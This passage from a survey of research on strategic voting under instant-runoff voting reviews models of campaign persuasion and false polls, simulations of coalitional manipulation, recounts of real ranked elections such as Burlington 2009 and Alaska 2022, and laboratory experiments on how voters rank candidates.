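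In a poll of this size, 1.25 per cent is ten people. To see how much the strategies depended on who happened to answer, the researchers drew 1,000 new samples at random from the original respondents, allowing repeats, and applied the same strategies to each. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each candidate finished in the top two alongside Trump.

| Votes added | Haley | Ramaswamy | DeSantis | Christie |
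|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 24.4 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Ramaswamy's strategy: 1.25% for Christie | 46.7 | 38.6 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| DeSantis's strategy: 2% for Christie, 0.87% for DeSantis | 33.1 | 38.1 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Christie's strategy: 3.75% for Christie, 0.87% for DeSantis | 11.5 | 37.9 | 23.8 | 26.8 |

On the original poll, each strategy was certain to work. Across the samples, Ramaswamy's succeeded 39 per cent of the time, Christie's 27 per cent and DeSantis's 20 per cent. Each was still better than doing nothing, and DeSantis's almost quadrupled his chance of success. But his strategy put Ramaswamy in second place nearly twice as often as it put DeSantis there. If the new voters for a rival also rank the candidate using the strategy second, the success rates rise to 43 per cent for Ramaswamy, 32 per cent for Christie and 27.5 per cent for DeSantis.

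The best strategy also changed from sample to sample. Among the samples where Ramaswamy missed the top two but could have reached it with at most 5 per cent more votes, helping Christie alone required the fewest added votes in 39 per cent, adding votes for Ramaswamy alone in 28 per cent, and a mixture of the two in 21 per cent. A campaign looking at one poll cannot tell which strategy is best. Resampling also accounts only for chance variation in who answered the poll, and Deshpande and colleagues cite research that puts real polling error at about twice the stated margin.

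The test is better evidence of fragility than of how tempting spoiler strategies are in a real IRV election, where second place wins nothing. But Deshpande and colleagues suggest that a runner-up might gain a later nomination or a cabinet post. None of the most efficient strategies for winning the seat in this poll involved a rival.

### Choosing what voters learn

A real campaign cannot add ballots at will, so it has to influence voters through what it tells them. Economists study this problem as Bayesian persuasion. They ask how far a sender, here the campaign, can change the result by choosing what to disclose. The sender knows something that voters don't and commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Voters know the rule and draw the correct conclusions from what they hear.

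Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and two candidates. The sender's candidate has taken one of three positions, A, B or C, and the voters think each equally likely. Position A is worth +1 to the first voter and −1 to the other two, B does the same for the second voter, and C for the third. The opponent is worth −1/4 to everybody. Without more information, all three voters expect −1/3 from the sender's candidate and choose the opponent. If they learn the position, two of the three still choose the opponent.

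Now suppose the sender picks at random one of the two positions the candidate has not taken and truthfully rules it out. If the position is A and the sender announces "not B", the first and third voters each see an even chance of +1 or −1. The average of zero is better than −1/4, so both vote for the sender's candidate, who wins two to one. Whatever the candidate's position, every statement is true and two of the three voters get a winner they like less than the opponent. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in an article also called *Persuading voters*, proved a general version of this result. A politician who controls a public source of evidence can design it to win over different coalitions depending on what it reveals, and under simple majority rule this can leave most voters worse off.

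Private messages are easier to design than public ones. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find the best set of private messages, one for each voter, both under plurality voting and under rules that elect a candidate who gets some fixed number of votes. For public messages, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any given factor of the best, because everyone hears the same message and the sender has to satisfy voters with conflicting interests at once. This is a worst-case result, so a campaign may still find a good public message in a particular race.

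*Social Media and Democracy* (2022) shows how much a sender can gain by knowing what individual voters already believe. Voters choose between two options, and each has a private clue that points to the better one with probability q. A sender who wants the worse option to win leaves alone the share 1 − q of voters whose clues are misleading. Among the rest, the sender can mislead a further 1 − q of the electorate before the messages lose their credibility. The worse option therefore gets 2(1 − q) of the vote, which is at least half when q is 75 per cent or lower. For example, it gets 60 per cent of the vote when q is 70 per cent, but only 40 per cent when q is 80 per cent.

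In these models, voters judge the candidates on their merits, and Castiglioni and colleagues state that a voter's payoff does not depend on what other voters do. The models therefore do not describe strategic ranking, since a compromise or pushover vote makes sense only in light of how others vote.

### False polls

In *Manipulation of Opinion Polls to Influence Iterative Elections*, Baumeister, Selker and Wilczynski (2020) model voters who do care about one another's votes, and a pollster who knows every ballot and announces false totals. Voters trust the announcement but can also see how some of their friends are voting, so the pollster must give each candidate at least as many votes as any one voter can see for that candidate. Voters change their ballots when they believe doing so would change the winner, and they react to the changes they see. Finding a false poll that elects a chosen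 candidate is NP-hard in general but manageable when there are few candidates, as in most real elections.

In *Do We Care About Poll Manipulation in Political Elections?*, Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski left friends out of the model and studied how often a false poll could make a target candidate win under plurality voting. The pollster picks an opponent whom at least half the voters like less than the target, and announces that the two are almost level, with the opponent just ahead and everyone else out of contention. All the voters who prefer the target to that opponent then vote for the target. For a broad class of randomly generated electorates, the chance of success approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. With five candidates and 100 voters, it is already at least 99 per cent.

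Whether the lie can change the winner depends heavily on its size. If the number of votes the pollster may move is small compared with the square root of the electorate (1,000 in an electorate of a million), the lie almost never changes the winner. If the pollster may move a fixed share of the vote, large enough to cover the gaps between the candidates, the lie can almost always change the winner. This result assumes voters who believe one pollster completely and have no other source, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

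The recipe does not carry over to IRV. In Case A under plurality voting, a pollster who wants Centre to win can announce that Left is out of the running, and Left's 32 supporters will move to Centre. Under IRV the same announcement gives them no reason to change their votes, because if Left finishes last their ballots pass to Centre anyway. To get them to compromise by ranking Centre first, the pollster has to convince them that Left will reach the final round and lose. Take the version of Case A where 19 of Centre's 28 supporters prefer Left, so that Left beats Right by 51 to 49. A poll that reported 17 instead of 19 would show Left losing by 51 to 49, and its first-choice figures could still be accurate. Few voters could check such a claim, but even fewer would see it or understand why it mattered.

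### Ranked ballots and promises to the base

A campaign can also use what it knows about the elimination order to decide what to promise. *Politics Transformed?* (Buisseret and Prato, 2024) compares IRV with plurality voting in a race with three candidates and three groups of voters, none of them a majority. Each candidate makes either a broad promise that every group values or a targeted promise that only the candidate's own group values, but values more than the broad one. All voters rank sincerely. Supporters of ranked ballots usually expect broader campaigns, because candidates want to be the second choice of their rivals' supporters.

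They found that this holds when the smallest group is about equally distant from the other two. If the groups split three ways, the smallest group's candidate drops out first, and its voters' second choices are then worth competing for. The largest group's candidate always has more reason to campaign broadly under IRV than under plurality.

The opposite can happen to the second-largest group's candidate. Buisseret and Prato give the example of a district where Democrats are the largest group, but moderate and conservative Republicans together outnumber them. Under plurality, the moderate Republican must unite both Republican groups, because a split elects the Democrat. Under IRV, the moderate only has to finish ahead of the conservative, whose supporters will rank the moderate above the Democrat. The moderate's priority is then to hold on to the moderate base, and a promise targeted at that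 base can be the better choice. This strategy exploits predictable transfers without asking anyone to rank falsely.

The models differ in which rules they cover and in how voters respond:

| Model | Voting rules | What the campaign or pollster controls | How voters respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | IRV and STV | Ballots to add or change | They don't; all other ballots stay fixed |
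| Buisseret and Prato | IRV and plurality | Promises | Rank sincerely |
| Alonso and Câmara | Majority, supermajority and unanimity | Public evidence | Judge on the merits |
| Castiglioni and colleagues | Plurality, or a fixed number of votes | Public or private messages | Judge on the merits |
| *Social Media and Democracy* | Majority vote on two options | Private messages | Judge on the merits |
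| Baumeister and colleagues | Plurality and veto | A false poll | Vote strategically |
| Mousseau and colleagues | Plurality | A false poll | Vote strategically |

No model in the table has both ranked ballots and voters who change their rankings because of what a campaign tells them about the race. The argument that a campaign could organise strategic ranking therefore has to combine results from separate models, and it is only as plausible as the conditions below.

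### What coordinated strategic ranking requires

For a campaign to win by getting its supporters to rank falsely, five things have to be true together.

1. Two candidates are close enough in the elimination order for a few votes to change which of them drops out.
2. The campaign can predict the transfers that would follow, including those that the sincere count would never reveal.
3. It can contact enough of the right supporters.
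4. A sufficient number of them comply, although the ballot is secret and the campaign cannot check.
5. No rival notices and responds in time.

The third and fourth conditions combine into a simple product:

Votes moved = supporters × share reached × share of those who comply

A pushover works only if the number of votes moved falls inside the window. In Case B with 100,000 voters, Right has 40,000 supporters and the window runs from 2,001 to 3,999. If the campaign reaches half of them and 15 per cent of those reached comply, it moves 3,000 votes and wins. If it reaches 60 per cent and 18 per cent of those comply, it moves 4,320 and elects Left. If it reaches 45 per cent and 11 per cent of those comply, it moves 1,980 and nothing changes. Errors of this size would be unsurprising from a campaign that has probably never tried this before. In San Francisco, if Engardio's campaign had reached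 half of its 14,119 supporters, between 11.30 and 11.36 per cent of those reached would have had to comply.

For a compromise, the product only has to reach a minimum, which in Case A with 100,000 voters is 2,001 of Left's 32,000 supporters. But Left's campaign has little reason to ask its supporters to desert Left, and Centre's campaign has a worse list of those supporters and less of their trust. With a pushover, the request comes from the voters' own favourite, whom they are more likely to believe, but the tactic, unlike a compromise, can elect their last choice. Experiments and election records are needed to estimate how many supporters follow either kind of request.

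Deshpande and colleagues leave out the fifth condition because they hold every other ballot fixed. In the San Francisco race, a small response would have been enough. Each extra first choice for Melgar raises by one the number of votes that Engardio's supporters must lend to Nguyen, so five new voters who ranked only Melgar would have closed the window. Melgar would have needed 808 such voters to close the wider window for new Nguyen voters. An appeal to several thousand people is hard to hide from a rival campaign, and Nguyen's campaign would have had its own reason to pass it on, because Nguyen wins the seat if 804 or more votes are lent.

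## How often a strategy would have paid, in simulations and on real ballots

Cases A and B are invented electorates in which a compromise or pushover strategy works. Researchers have tried to count how often real electorates look like them. Some generated thousands of elections from surveys and checked each one for a false ranking that would have worked. Others recounted the ballots of real elections after adding or changing some.

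### Groups that know every ballot

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) checked, for each simulated election, whether all the voters who preferred a particular losing candidate to the winner could have elected that candidate by changing their ballots together. The test favored strategic voters because it assumed that they knew how everyone else had voted and that nobody else would respond.

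Their main source was the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which Germans rate politicians. From 610 of these surveys, held between 1977 and 2008, they built 126,637 elections, one for every three politicians rated in the same survey. Under IRV, some group could have gained in only 2 per cent of them. The table sets their results beside a theoretical measure, explained below, from Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*

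| Rule | Survey elections in which some group could have gained | Agreement needed to protect the winner, with five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| IRV | 2.0% | Any above zero |
| Two-round system | 2.0% (same as IRV with three candidates) | 9.1% |
| Maximin | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| Borda | 37.7% | 50.0% |

Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the test on 847 elections built from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and on four mathematical models of voters. IRV was again among the hardest rules to manipulate. In the least realistic model, where every ranking is equally likely, most other rules could be manipulated almost all the time.

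*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) explains IRV's resilience using the "Super Condorcet Winner", a candidate found in some elections who gets more than an equal share of the votes against any set of rivals. That means more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on.

Suppose C is a candidate of this kind and some voters would rather elect D. D can win only by staying in the count until the end, so in every round these voters' sincere ballots count for D or someone they like even more, never for C. Changing their ballots therefore cannot take any votes from C. C keeps more than an equal share in every round, so C is never last and always wins.

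Centre beats each rival in a two-way contest in Cases A and B, but both cases are open to strategy because Centre has less than a third of the first choices, 28 of 100 in Case A and 31 in Case B. If Centre had 34 and still won both two-way contests, no group of voters who preferred someone else could stop it from winning.

Durand found that Super Condorcet Winners are common in real elections. He used FairVote's ballots from 162 American IRV elections with three to 11 candidates. Many voters had left candidates unranked, so Durand completed their rankings at random and made 62 versions of each election. A Super Condorcet Winner existed in 96.2 per cent of the versions, and in 96.3 per cent no group of voters could have gained by voting strategically. The remaining 3.7 per cent is equal to about six elections. The random completion makes this figure less certain, because a voter who left the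 lower places blank may have had no preference to act on. When Netflix users' film ratings were treated as votes, no group could have gained under IRV in 95.9 per cent of cases.

In more than three-quarters of the American cases where a group could have gained by voting strategically, its members would have had to split themselves between different rankings, as in a pushover. A compromise is much simpler to organise. It works whenever more than half the voters prefer a particular losing candidate to the winner, since they can all rank that candidate first. The American data suggest that this happens in about one IRV election in a hundred.

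The right-hand column of the table comes from a model in which some share of the voters have the same ranking and everyone else ranks the candidates at random. The shared ranking represents the broad advantage that one candidate usually has in a real election. Each rule has a critical share, below which some group in a large electorate can almost always gain by voting strategically, and above which almost none can. For plurality with m candidates, the critical share is (m − 2)/(3m − 2), or 3/13 with five. For Borda it is (m − 2)/(m + 1), which approaches 100 per cent as candidates are added. For IRV it is zero with any number of candidates, because even a slight common preference makes the favoured candidate a Super Condorcet Winner when the electorate is large enough. Durand found that the model put the rules in nearly the same order as the American elections and the film ratings did.

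The protection disappears if no candidate has any advantage. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) calculates how often some group could gain by voting strategically in a very large electorate that ranks candidates completely at random. Under IRV, this is possible in 17 per cent of elections with three candidates, 35 per cent with four, 50 per cent with five and 88 per cent with ten. Under the two-round system, it is possible in 100 per cent of elections with only four. No real electorate is this evenly divided, but the figures suggest that a crowded race without a clear favourite offers more openings than an ordinary one.

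All these studies count an election as open to strategy even if the group would need half the electorate or an exact number of voters. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore interpret the rate as how often voters would regret a sincere ballot after the count, not how vulnerable the election was beforehand. Green-Armytage and colleagues mention ways to refine the measure, such as accounting for the size of the group, the margin for error or how easily other voters could block the strategy. Any of these would lower the rate. The figures are so closer to an upper limit on how often a campaign could succeed by honestly coordinating voters who share an interest. They do not cover campaigns that mislead voters into acting against their own preferences.

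### Voters who are unsure of the result

In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, on the *Journal of Politics* blog, Eggers and Nowacki describe their study of whether voters should submit a false ranking when they don't yet know the result. They took the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys. For each voter, they compared the sincere ballot with the ballot that had the highest expected value, under plurality and under IRV. They varied how precisely voters could predict the result and how many other voters were strategic.

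When voters' predictions were fairly precise and few voted strategically, the average gain from voting strategically instead of always sincerely was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The ratio was even higher when voters were less certain and more of them voted strategically.

Under IRV, voters have less incentive to vote strategically when others are doing so. In Case A, Centre is already going to win once three of Left's supporters have compromised, so a fourth compromise makes no difference. In Case B, Left wins if too many of Right's supporters cast pushover votes, so each of them risks helping Left by casting one.

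Under plurality, the effect is often the opposite. A plurality count in Case A would be Right 40, Left 32 and Centre 28. If eight of the 16 Centre supporters who prefer Left to Right switch to Left, Left draws level with Right and Centre falls to 20. The other eight then have a much stronger reason to switch. This feedback is consistent with the widening gap that Eggers and Nowacki found, although their summary does not report the change under plurality separately.

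One of their results supports the sceptics of IRV. When predictions were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, a larger proportion of voters, on average, could gain by voting insincerely under IRV than under plurality, although each gained less. For some sets of preferences, the proportion was much larger. A campaign with good private polling would have both precise predictions and sincere voting by others if other voters knew little. The opportunities tended to disappear when predictions became less precise or more people voted strategically.

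This is compatible with the finding that groups could rarely have changed the result. Before an election, a false ranking can improve a voter's expected outcome even if it has only a tiny chance of changing the result. Once the votes are counted, the winner may turn out to have been too strong for any group to defeat.

### Neural networks with partial information

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested how hard it is to find a good false ranking with the kind of information a poll might provide. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, programs that learn from examples, in 26 sizes. Each network acted as one voter in an election with five to 21 voters and three to six candidates, under one of eight voting rules.

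A network received the voter's own valuation of each candidate and one of six types of information about everyone's sincere votes, such as the first-choice totals, the winner, or the result of every two-way contest. It then gave a probability to each possible ranking, of which there are 720 with six candidates. Training rewarded it for putting probability on the best rankings, and in the tests it cast the ranking to which it had given the highest probability. The researchers scored each ballot by how much it improved the voter's expected result, as a fraction of the difference in value between the voter's favourite and least-liked candidates. A ballot that worsened that result scored below zero.

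They compared these scores with those of an ideal manipulator, which had access to every other ballot and always chose the best response. The ideal manipulator did well under IRV, better than under some of the other rules, but the networks did not do well under IRV. The networks gained a good deal under Borda, even when their only information was who would beat whom in two-way contests, and small networks were enough to learn how.

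First-choice totals, which most published polls report, were of little use to the networks. In six-candidate elections, the networks could gain from them only under plurality and perhaps slightly under Borda. With more candidates, an ideal manipulator could gain more, but the networks achieved a smaller fraction of that gain.

Under IRV, networks that knew only who would win if everyone voted sincerely achieved between 30 and 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under maximin and a related Condorcet method, they gained almost nothing or lost. Left's supporters in Case A likewise need to know only who would win to compromise safely.

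Across the three models that Holliday and colleagues used to generate voters, maximin and the related method were the hardest rules to manipulate overall. IRV was the hardest in the coalition studies. The results differ partly because the coalition studies let any number of voters act together and count how often they could succeed, whereas Holliday and colleagues measured how much a single voter gained.

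The simulations used small electorates because a single vote almost never decides a large one. The results therefore apply most directly to committees and boards. For public elections, they mainly show that the information needed to exploit IRV is harder to use than that needed to exploit Borda. A campaign with complete rankings from a good poll would be better placed than any of the networks, but worse placed than the ideal manipulator.

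### Recounting real elections

Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune examined 182 American ranked elections held between 2004 and 2022. They found that the failures theorists warn about, including spoilers, monotonicity failures and the defeat of a candidate who would have beaten each rival one-on-one, were all rare. Such a candidate lost in only two elections: the 2009 race for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022. In both, voters could have changed the winner by compromising.

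*Simpler Than You Think* tested a different strategy, adding new voters as Deshpande and colleagues did, in 110 contests, covering 54 Democratic primaries in New York City in 2021, 52 general elections in Alaska in 2024 and four elections for Portland's city council in 2024. Portland fills three seats in each district by STV, while the New York and Alaska contests each elect one winner by IRV. For every candidate with a realistic chance, the researchers calculated the fewest extra ballots needed to win and whether that smallest set included any votes for a rival.

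In all 110 contests, whenever a candidate could have won with fewer than 20 per cent more ballots, adding first choices for that candidate alone took the fewest extra ballots. In Alaska, this held even when the researchers doubled the number of ballots.

The 11 New York exceptions all involved candidates who had lost badly. In District 18, one candidate would have needed 27.9 per cent more ballots by adding only first choices, or 27.4 per cent if 2.4 points of that went to a rival. The reduction was larger in District 23, where giving 2.2 points to a rival cut one candidate's requirement from 27.0 to 20.3 per cent. Even that would mean raising turnout by a fifth, entirely with voters the campaign chose, and a campaign able to do so would have little need for the strategy.

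Portland's results were nearly as simple, although as many as 30 candidates stood in a district. To win, the closest loser needed 1.6 per cent more ballots in District 1 and about 1.1 per cent more in District 4, all of them votes for that candidate. The researchers also resampled each district's ballots 100 times, as Deshpande and colleagues had done with the 2023 Republican poll. In some samples from Districts 1 and 2, the smallest winning addition included votes for other candidates, but these were usually less than 5 per cent of the added votes.

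Unfinished rankings were a more realistic opportunity. In New York's mayoral primary, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 7,197 votes in the final round, after more than 140,000 ballots had run out of choices. When the researchers completed those ballots by copying the rankings of voters with the same first choice, Garcia won with high probability. The same procedure probably changed the winner in two other close races, for Queens borough president and for one seat in Alaska's House. But when they completed New York's ballots from the rankings of all voters, the winners almost certainly stayed the same. If the first method is more accurate, Garcia's campaign could have won by persuading voters to rank one more candidate, without anyone ranking falsely.

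The spoiler strategies in the Republican poll do not contradict these findings, because they required the least effort only for reaching second place, and the study of 110 contests examined what it would take to win a seat.

The choice of elections also matters. Most of the single-winner contests were party primaries in one city or general elections in one state, and some had only two candidates, leaving no weak rival to help. They did not include the 2020 race in San Francisco's District 7, where 798 votes for Nguyen, only about 2 per cent of the ballots still in the count, would have elected Engardio. That race shows that the 20 per cent threshold does not always hold, but one race cannot show how common such exceptions are.

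The calculations also use complete cast vote records, which are available only after the election. A campaign has only polls to plan with, and polls contain errors. The records show how people ranked the candidates, which may already differ from their preferences.

The most important omission is changed ballots. *Simpler Than You Think* treats added ballots as a conservative measure, since a campaign that can choose whose ballots to change never needs to change more than it would have to add. This doesn't show which kind of change would be easiest, or whether those voters would have any reason to agree. The two elections that Graham-Squire and McCune identified show the difference.

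### Burlington and Alaska

In Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, the final three candidates were Kurt Wright (Republican), Bob Kiss (Progressive) and Andy Montroll (Democrat). Montroll came last and was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright. In Alaska in August 2022, the final three were Mary Peltola (Democrat), Sarah Palin (Republican) and Nick Begich (Republican). Begich came last and was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin. The vote totals below come from the official counts, and the two-way contests and second choices come from the ballot records.

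| | Burlington, 2009 | Alaska, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes with three candidates left | Wright 3,294; Kiss 2,981; Montroll 2,554 | Peltola 75,799; Palin 58,973; Begich 53,810 |
| Final round | Kiss 4,313; Wright 4,061 | Peltola 91,266; Palin 86,026 |
| Winner against the candidate who came third | Montroll beats Kiss by about 54 to 46 per cent | Begich beats Peltola by about 52.5 to 47.5 per cent |
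| Voters with a reason to compromise | About 1,500 Wright supporters who preferred Montroll to Kiss | About 34,000 Palin supporters who preferred Begich to Peltola |
| Fewest who had to rank the third candidate first | 371 | 2,582 |
| As a share of those voters | About one in four | About one in 13 |

The arithmetic in Alaska is the same as in Case A. Begich trailed Palin by 5,163 votes, and each Palin supporter who ranked Begich first instead would have closed the gap by two. If 2,582 had done so, Begich would have had 56,392 votes and Palin 56,391. Palin would have been eliminated, and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Any larger number of the 34,000 would also have worked.

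In Burlington, Montroll could have won by taking 371 votes from Wright, fewer than the 428 he needed to overtake Kiss, because each vote taken would also have lowered Wright's total. The count would then have been Kiss 2,981, Montroll 2,925 and Wright 2,923. Wright, who had been leading, would have been eliminated, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss in the final round.

A study of added ballots alone would have found nothing unusual in either election. To win, Montroll needed 428 new voters and Begich 5,164, while Wright and Palin, the runners-up, needed 253 and 5,241. In every case, the fewest added ballots that would have elected a candidate were ones ranking that candidate first. Yet in both elections, hundreds or thousands of voters had a good reason to rank candidates falsely.

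Peltola's supporters faced the opposite danger, that gaining first choices could make her lose. Both elections meet Miller's two conditions for this. If 5,164 of the Palin supporters who ranked nobody else had instead ranked Peltola first, Palin would have fallen behind Begich and been eliminated. Begich would then have beaten Peltola despite her larger first-choice count.

To see the value of a compromise before the August election, a Palin supporter would have had to judge three things.

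1. Palin might lose to Peltola in the final round. Peltola won it by only 51.5 to 48.5 per cent, a gap that an ordinary poll could easily have missed or reversed.
2. Begich would beat Peltola. First-choice figures pointed the wrong way, because they put Begich last.
3. Begich was close enough to Palin for a few thousand votes to matter.

The voter did not have to be certain about any of these judgements. With the values used earlier (10 for the favourite, 6 for the second choice and 0 for the last), a voter who was sure that Begich would beat Peltola should have compromised if Palin's chance of losing to Peltola was above 40 per cent, so a toss-up was enough. If the voter valued Begich at only 2, that chance had to be above 80 per cent. The third judgement matters least, because a compromiser's ballot returns to the favourite if too few others compromise.

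The real risk was misjudging the final round, as in the version of Case A where Left would have won. Burlington's voters faced the same risk and may have found it harder to see because Wright led until the last round, which he lost by 252 votes.

The August count later made this information public, although Begich's supporters split differently between the other two candidates when all three ran again in November 2022. Before August, Begich's campaign had the strongest reason to learn this information and share it.

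## Experiments on how voters rank when they see poll information

Sharing that information would have helped Begich only if Palin's supporters had known how to use it. Experiments can test whether voters know how to use such information more directly than real ballots can. Experimenters usually pay each participant a different amount depending on which candidate wins, so they know each person's sincere ranking and which ranking would earn that person the most. They also control what each person learns about the other voters.

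### Ranking with every other ballot on view

*How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) is the most direct test of IRV. It recruited 104 people through two laboratories in Quebec City and Montreal. Each participant voted in a group with three computer programs and saw the programs' complete ballots before ranking every candidate. Participants earned 40 Canadian dollars if candidate A won, 30 if B won, 20 if C won and, in elections with a fourth candidate, 10 if D won. A random draw settled ties. Participants had to pass a test on how the count worked before they could vote.

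The researchers chose six sets of computer ballots, three with three candidates and three with four, in which the participant's own ballot could change the result. Each participant voted on every set twice in a row under IRV and twice in a row under the Borda count, for a total of 24 elections. One of these, drawn at random, determined the payment.

Unlike real voters, participants knew exactly how everyone else had voted. The experiment therefore separates the difficulty of working out the best ballot from the difficulty of predicting other people's votes.

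Two of the elections show how much can depend on transfers. In both, one computer ranked B first and two ranked C first, so a poll of first choices would give the same result in each.

In one experimental election, the computers' ballots were BAC, CAB and CAB. If the participant votes sincerely and ranks A first, A and B tie for last with one vote each. A random draw eliminates one of them, and that candidate's ballot passes to the other, who then ties with C. The participant earns $27.50 on average. Ranking B first eliminates A immediately and leaves B tied with C, for an average of $25.

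In the other election, the ballots were BCA, CAB and CBA. If B loses the draw, its ballot now passes to C, who wins outright. Sincere voting is worth $22.50 and ranking B first is worth $25, so compromising pays. On the first attempt, 36 per cent of participants swapped A and B when it would lose them money and 39 per cent when it would earn them more. The table gives the results of all six elections under IRV.

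| Computers' ballots | Best ballot | Cast a best ballot | Ranked sincerely | Swapped their top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAC, CAB, CAB | Sincere | 22.1% | 22.1% | 35.6% |
| BAC, BAC, CAB | Sincere | 25.0% | 25.0% | 56.7% |
| BADC, CDAB, DBAC | Any with A first and B second | 27.0% | 26.0% | 35.6% |
| BCA, CAB, CBA | Any with B first | 49.0% | 18.3% | 39.4% |
| BCDA, DBAC, DACB | Any with B first | 62.6% | 9.6% | 46.2% |
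| DBCA, CBAD, CABD | Any with B first and C above D | 26.9% | 19.2% | 17.3% |

Overall, 35.4 per cent of first-attempt ballots were the best possible under IRV, against 49.2 per cent under Borda. Random ranking under IRV would have produced a best ballot about 19 per cent of the time. But IRV participants cast the same rankings almost as often (34.4 per cent of the time) in elections where those rankings were not the best. The corresponding figure under Borda was 20.4 per cent, so Borda participants were adjusting their ballots to the situation.

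Advocates of IRV often argue that voters will give up on strategy because it is too complicated, and will rank sincerely. The laboratory results supported the first claim but not the second. Sincere ballots made up 20.0 per cent under IRV and 18.6 per cent under Borda, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common response to IRV was to swap the top two candidates. Participants did this on 38.5 per cent of ballots, compared with 28.0 per cent under Borda. They did it more often in the three IRV elections where it hurt them (43 per cent on average) than in the three where it helped (34 per cent).

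In the second election in the table, the sincere ballot paid at least $30 and had a one-in-four chance of paying $40. Swapping A and B paid exactly $30. More than half of the participants swapped them. Risk aversion cannot explain this, because the sincere ballot could not have left them worse off. They may have favoured B because two of the three computers ranked it first. Across all six elections, 23.4 per cent of IRV ballots used the ranking closest to the computers' rankings, which was never the best choice. Participants chose the closest ranking about as often under Borda.

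Voters found it harder to choose the best ballot with four candidates than with three. In Dellis and Kröger's statistical model, the predicted share of best ballots fell from 46 per cent with three candidates to 34 per cent with four under IRV, and from 62 to 38 per cent under Borda. The raw share under IRV was higher with four candidates, partly because six different rankings all counted as best in one of those elections, which the model allowed for.

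### Practice, effort and earnings

After each IRV election, participants saw the order in which candidates had dropped out, who had won and how much they themselves would earn. Then they faced the same three ballots again. Under IRV, 47 per cent changed their vote, but the share of best ballots rose only from 35.4 to 38.8 per cent, which could be due to chance. Under Borda, 26 per cent changed their vote, and the share of best ballots rose from 49.2 to 53.5 per cent, a statistically significant increase.

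Only 61.5 per cent of participants who had found the best ballot under IRV cast it again, compared with 91.9 per cent under Borda. Random draws may have contributed, because the best IRV ballot could still end in defeat.

Thinking for longer made participants more likely to find the best ballot under Borda but not under IRV. Scoring higher on a numeracy test didn't help under IRV either, though people with a graduate degree did somewhat better. Only two of the 104 participants chose a best ballot on the first attempt in all 12 situations. Participants took an average of 170 seconds for each IRV election and 81 seconds for each Borda election.

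Dellis and Kröger list each candidate's chance of winning for every possible ballot, so we can compare what participants earned with what they would have earned by following simple habits. The table gives the average expected payoff over the six elections.

| How the participant votes | IRV | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Always casts the best ballot | $25.94 | $34.17 |
| Always ranks sincerely | $24.27 | $28.33 |
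| Always swaps the top two | $24.58 | $28.33 |
| Participants' actual average, first attempt | $23.21 | $28.33 |

Under IRV, perfect strategy was worth only $1.67 more than always telling the truth, against $5.84 under Borda. This agrees with the simulations in which IRV gave weaker incentives for strategic voting than other rules. Participants under IRV earned less than they would have by always telling the truth or always swapping, without looking at the other ballots. Swapping paid in half of the elections, so it was not a bad habit in itself, but many participants also copied the computers or cast ballots that fitted no obvious pattern.

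### Knowing preferences and knowing votes

Dellis and Kröger gave everyone complete information. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, instead varied how much participants knew when voting under the Borda count. They found surprisingly few attempts to manipulate the result, even among participants who knew they had better information than others about the group's preferences. Manipulation became significantly more common when participants also learned how the others had voted.

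A campaign could use private polling to tell its supporters what other voters want, but they would still have to guess how those voters will vote, and some of those voters may be voting strategically too. Kube and Puppe concluded that this uncertainty played a key role, and that concern about unequal payoffs played almost none. A campaign that wanted to organise strategic ranking would need to convince its supporters that it knew how other voters would vote, as well as what they preferred.

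The Borda result may not fully carry over to IRV, because burying is an easy manipulation to find under Borda. In the election with ballots BAC, BAC and CAB, ranking B last guaranteed a win for A, and 48.1 per cent of Dellis and Kröger's participants did so on the first attempt. In *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, Bassi (2015) found that plurality voting produced the most best responses and the most sincere votes, while Borda produced the fewest of each. Both studies found that many Borda ballots are neither sincere nor the best available, so a false ranking in an experiment does not prove that the voter had a sound plan.

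In an experiment published in 2010, Karine Van der Straeten and colleagues had groups of 21 or 63 people choose among five candidates arranged along a line, under plurality voting, a two-round system, approval voting (in which voters may support as many candidates as they like) and IRV. Participants had no poll but learned about the candidates' chances by voting repeatedly in the same electorate. According to Dellis and Kröger's summary, complexity again made it harder to vote strategically. IRV ballots differed from the sincere ranking by one reversed pair on average, which is consistent with the habit of swapping the top two. This habit is probably not just a product of the four-voter design, since these groups were much larger and no one saw the other ballots.

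### Polls under plurality voting

Most experiments on polls use plurality voting. In a classic 1993 experiment, Robert Forsythe and colleagues used payments to give participants preferences: a majority was split between two similar candidates, while a minority, larger than either half of the majority, preferred a third. If everyone voted sincerely, the third candidate won, even though most participants liked that candidate least. The third candidate won significantly less often when a poll was held before the election.

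Participants in that experiment already knew how preferences were distributed, so the poll gave them no new information about what others wanted. It showed the majority which of its two candidates to unite behind. Kube and Puppe found the same distinction under Borda between knowing people's preferences and knowing how they will vote.

Polls have less of this work to do under IRV, where transfers can unite a divided majority without any coordination.

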